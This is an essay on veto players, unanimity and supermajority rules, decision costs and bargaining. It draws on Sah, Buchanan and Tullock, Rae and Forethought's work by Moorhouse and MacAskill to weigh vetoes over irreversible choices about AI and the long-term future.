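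These figures change if the players tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that half the time all ten players follow one adviser, who is right 90% of the time, and that the rest of the time they judge independently. A good change now passes 62% of the time instead of 35%, but a bad change, which almost never passed before, passes 5% of the time. Governments that all relied on the same AI system for advice could lose much of the protection that their separate vetoes seem to offer.

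Keeping the players apart is only a partial remedy, because they could not correct each other's mistakes. Sah warned in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991) that communication can also spread errors and that coordination causes delays, which probably do more harm when circumstances are changing fast.

Bargaining lowers the chance of agreement further. If each of the ten independent players also has a 10% chance of holding out for a better deal on a change he knows to be good, the chance that a good change passes falls from 35% to 12%. The players may also have different aims, though Sah and Stiglitz assumed they share the same ones. A change that is good overall can still harm one player, who would be right to refuse it from his own point of view.

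Sah described another way to guard against bad decisions, which is to divide authority instead of requiring everyone to agree. If five investment managers each look after a fifth of a fund, the average return is the same as with one manager, but a single bad manager can lose only a fifth of the money. Sah thought that countries with highly centralised power have more variable results for the same reason. Dividing authority works when the parts are separate, but it would not protect four countries from a dangerous AI system that a fifth had built.

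### The cost of being overruled

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that someone who does not know which side he will be on in later votes should choose the voting rule that minimizes the harm of being overruled plus the effort of reaching agreement.

They drew these costs as curves without giving specific formulas, but a simple pair shows how the choice works. Let *x* be the share of people who must agree. Suppose the expected harm is *c*(1 − *x*), which vanishes at unanimity, and the cost of agreement is *dx*/(1 − *x*), which grows without limit as unanimity approaches. The total is lowest at

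*x* = 1 − √(*d*/*c*)

If *c* is 100 and *d* is 10, the best rule requires about 68%. If the potential harm is ten times as large, the best rule requires 90%.

Buchanan and Tullock concluded that different subjects need different decision rules. They expected people to want near-unanimity before a government could change established property rights. For example, a zoning board may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours to allow a new use for a piece of land. In a later chapter of the same book, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they accept that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if the effort of deciding were all that mattered.

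Compensation can make vetoes less obstructive. *The Rule of Unanimity*, also from the book, gives the example of a factory whose smoke damages nearby homes. If cleaner air is worth more to the residents than the equipment to reduce the smoke costs, they can pay for the equipment through a tax, and the factory's owners will agree. If bargaining cost nothing, every worthwhile change could pass unanimously in this way. But people not yet born can't pay for a change or demand compensation for one.

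Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, objected that no rule can protect everyone from being overruled, because when people disagree about whether to act, doing nothing also goes against somebody's will. He remarked that under a rule of universal consent, he could refuse to give up his twenty-seventh fur coat while someone else's sick child went hungry.

In 1969 he had shown that majority rule gives people the best chance of being on the winning side. Suppose five people each have an even chance of wanting a proposed change. Under majority rule, each person loses 31% of the time. Half of those losses are changes the person opposed that pass, and half are changes the person wanted that fail. Under unanimity, nobody gets a change they don't want, but each person wants a change and fails to get it 47% of the time.

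Requiring unanimity gives the lowest expected loss in this example only if an unwanted change hurts an opponent more than four times as much as missing a wanted change hurts a supporter. With *n* people, the ratio must exceed *n* − 1, because under unanimity one opponent can block a change that the other *n* − 1 people want.

Later critics argued that supermajority rules can even harm the minorities they are supposed to protect. Suppose that in the budget example A and B have three seats each and C has two. If a budget needs five votes, any two parties can pass one. When A and B agree to spend 50 billion on each item, C can win A over by offering 25 for defence and 55 for social security. If a budget needs six votes, C loses all its influence, because A and C have only five votes together. If it needs seven, C has a veto, and spending stays at 30 billion on each item.

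Under majority rule, C's protection is the chance to join the next majority. That chance helps C considerably in a dispute over budgets, which parliament can revise every year, but does little against a decision that no later majority can reverse.

Constitutional scholars still disagree about how many such protections a democracy needs. In their essay *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue that some limits on majorities are essential to democracy while others subvert it. They favour a few strong limits and think the healthiest democracies today empower majorities.

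### How good a default is likely to be

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that only a narrow range of futures come close to the best that humanity could achieve. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. A future falls short of half if a gamble with even odds of the best feasible future or extinction would be better than that future for certain.

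They illustrate the argument with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, which might include happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth 1/2⁵, or about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half of that.

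In this model, a veto that keeps a single flaw in place can greatly reduce the future's value. If four factors are at 0.9 and the fifth is at 0.1, the future is worth about 0.07. Raising the fifth to 0.9 would increase that to 0.59.

The people living in such a future might not notice the flaw. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a rich, free and happy society that owns vast numbers of digital beings and treats them much worse than it should. Giving those beings full voting rights could also be a grave mistake if human values have special importance, because the beings might soon outnumber human voters. Moorhouse and MacAskill think there is often no safe option that is acceptable on every reasonable moral view.

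A default that survives only because nobody can agree to replace it is unlikely to be close to the best, but a replacement chosen at random would probably be no better. This is a reason to keep the ability to correct a default, and it favours vetoes only if they stop more bad changes than corrections.

Whether many vetoes help also depends on what people value. On some views, value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. A wonderful society confined to the Milky Way would then achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, so a permanent veto on settling other galaxies would be a disaster. On other views, additional good things add less and less value, while even a little suffering spoils the result. People with these views might care more about a veto over cruelty than about expansion. Someone who would be content with a hundred billion free and happy people could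 welcome vetoes that protected such a society, although Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a moral theory so easily satisfied is plausible.

### Trade between people with different values

MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5% to 10%, partly because of arguments about trade that he and Moorhouse set out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They doubt that most people will come to share the right values, even with superintelligent advisers, because people who start from different beliefs may diverge further as they reason. But a minority with the right values might be enough for a good future if it can trade with everyone else.

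Suppose one group wants a pleasant human society in the Milky Way and cares little about other galaxies, while another wants as many flourishing lives as possible anywhere. Splitting every galaxy equally would give each group about half of what it wants, but both would get nearly everything they want if the first took the Milky Way and the second took the other 20 billion or so galaxies within reach.

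Trade achieves much less when two groups each want as many resources as possible for different purposes. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who both value worship but worship different gods. Each has more to gain from a deal with an environmentalist than with the other worshipper.

A veto can help a minority in such negotiations, because it gives the minority something to trade and stops the majority from banning what the minority values. But if everyone has a veto over everything, a third group can block a deal that does not affect it, or demand something in return for allowing it. Giving each group control over its own share of resources would protect it without this problem, as long as its use of them harmed nobody else.

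The default, meaning what happens without a deal, also matters. Suppose two equally skilled bargainers have 100 galaxies to divide and each values every galaxy equally. If neither gets any without a deal, John Nash's standard theory of bargaining predicts that they will take 50 each. If one already controls 40 and the other 60 will go to waste without a deal, it predicts 70 and 30. A default that favours whoever arrives first can therefore shape the final division even when everyone's consent is necessary.

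If vetoes delay a deal for decades, it could become harder to reach, because what people will accept may change. Forethought points out that people who are not yet very rich may be satisfied with a modest share, since wealth beyond that would add little to their lives. Once they have satisfied their ordinary wants, they may turn to ambitions that have no limit, such as owning more galaxies than anyone else.

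Threats could undo the benefits of trade. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob would probably think the world was worse than if Alice had never existed. An ordinary veto is less dangerous because a player who refuses a deal only leaves the others with the default, but it becomes as dangerous as a threat if that player can first make the default terrible.

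Even a few threats, if carried out, could be very harmful. If using a given amount of resources for harm is 100 times as bad as using it well is good, then using 1% for harm cancels out the good done by the other 99%. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so may lose resources to those who do. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied the problem closely, and that little has been written about it publicly because discussing threats may encourage them. They are unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that prevented threats. If such a system needed unanimous consent, anyone who expected to gain from threats could veto it.

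### Keeping options open

Uncertainty about values is a reason to avoid decisions that later generations cannot reverse. *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Stein's review of MacAskill's earlier book, explains that the present generation should not lock in its own judgements, because people today do not know what future people will value and future people will probably understand more. MacAskill has since recommended aiming for "viatopia", which *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes as a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future.

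Vetoes over irreversible steps could help preserve that freedom. Suppose such a step has a 70% chance of gaining 100 and a 30% chance of losing 100. Taking it now is worth 40 on average. If ten years of research would reveal the outcome, and waiting would reduce the possible gain to 90, waiting is worth 63 on average, because people would take the step only if it would turn out well. A veto player could therefore be right to block a step that looks good today.

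A veto on an irreversible step also has to hold every time someone proposes the step. If ten players sometimes share an adviser, as in the earlier example, a bad step has a 5% chance of passing at each vote. If the players' mistakes are independent from one vote to the next, the step is more likely than not to pass within 14 votes. A good reform that fails can also be proposed again, so repeated votes make delay less serious for reversible changes but increase the danger from irreversible ones.

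But inaction can also be irreversible. In the example above, waiting loses its advantage if the opportunity has more than about a 37% chance of disappearing in the meantime. While states block agreements, AI development continues, and the first to reach other star systems may claim them. Forethought notes that the first wave of settlement would capture essentially all the resources humanity can ever reach. A society could also become so afraid of moral error that it stifled the freedom and openness it needed to make progress.

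Vetoes therefore keep options open only if the default does so too. A rule against settling other star systems without general consent would create such a default if somebody could enforce it. But no such rule exists, and the states that would have to agree to it include those most likely to gain from settling first. They would also have to agree on which steps count as irreversible. Someone who wants to leave other star systems untouched would count the first settlement, while someone who thinks empty planets are a waste might also count another thousand years of delay.
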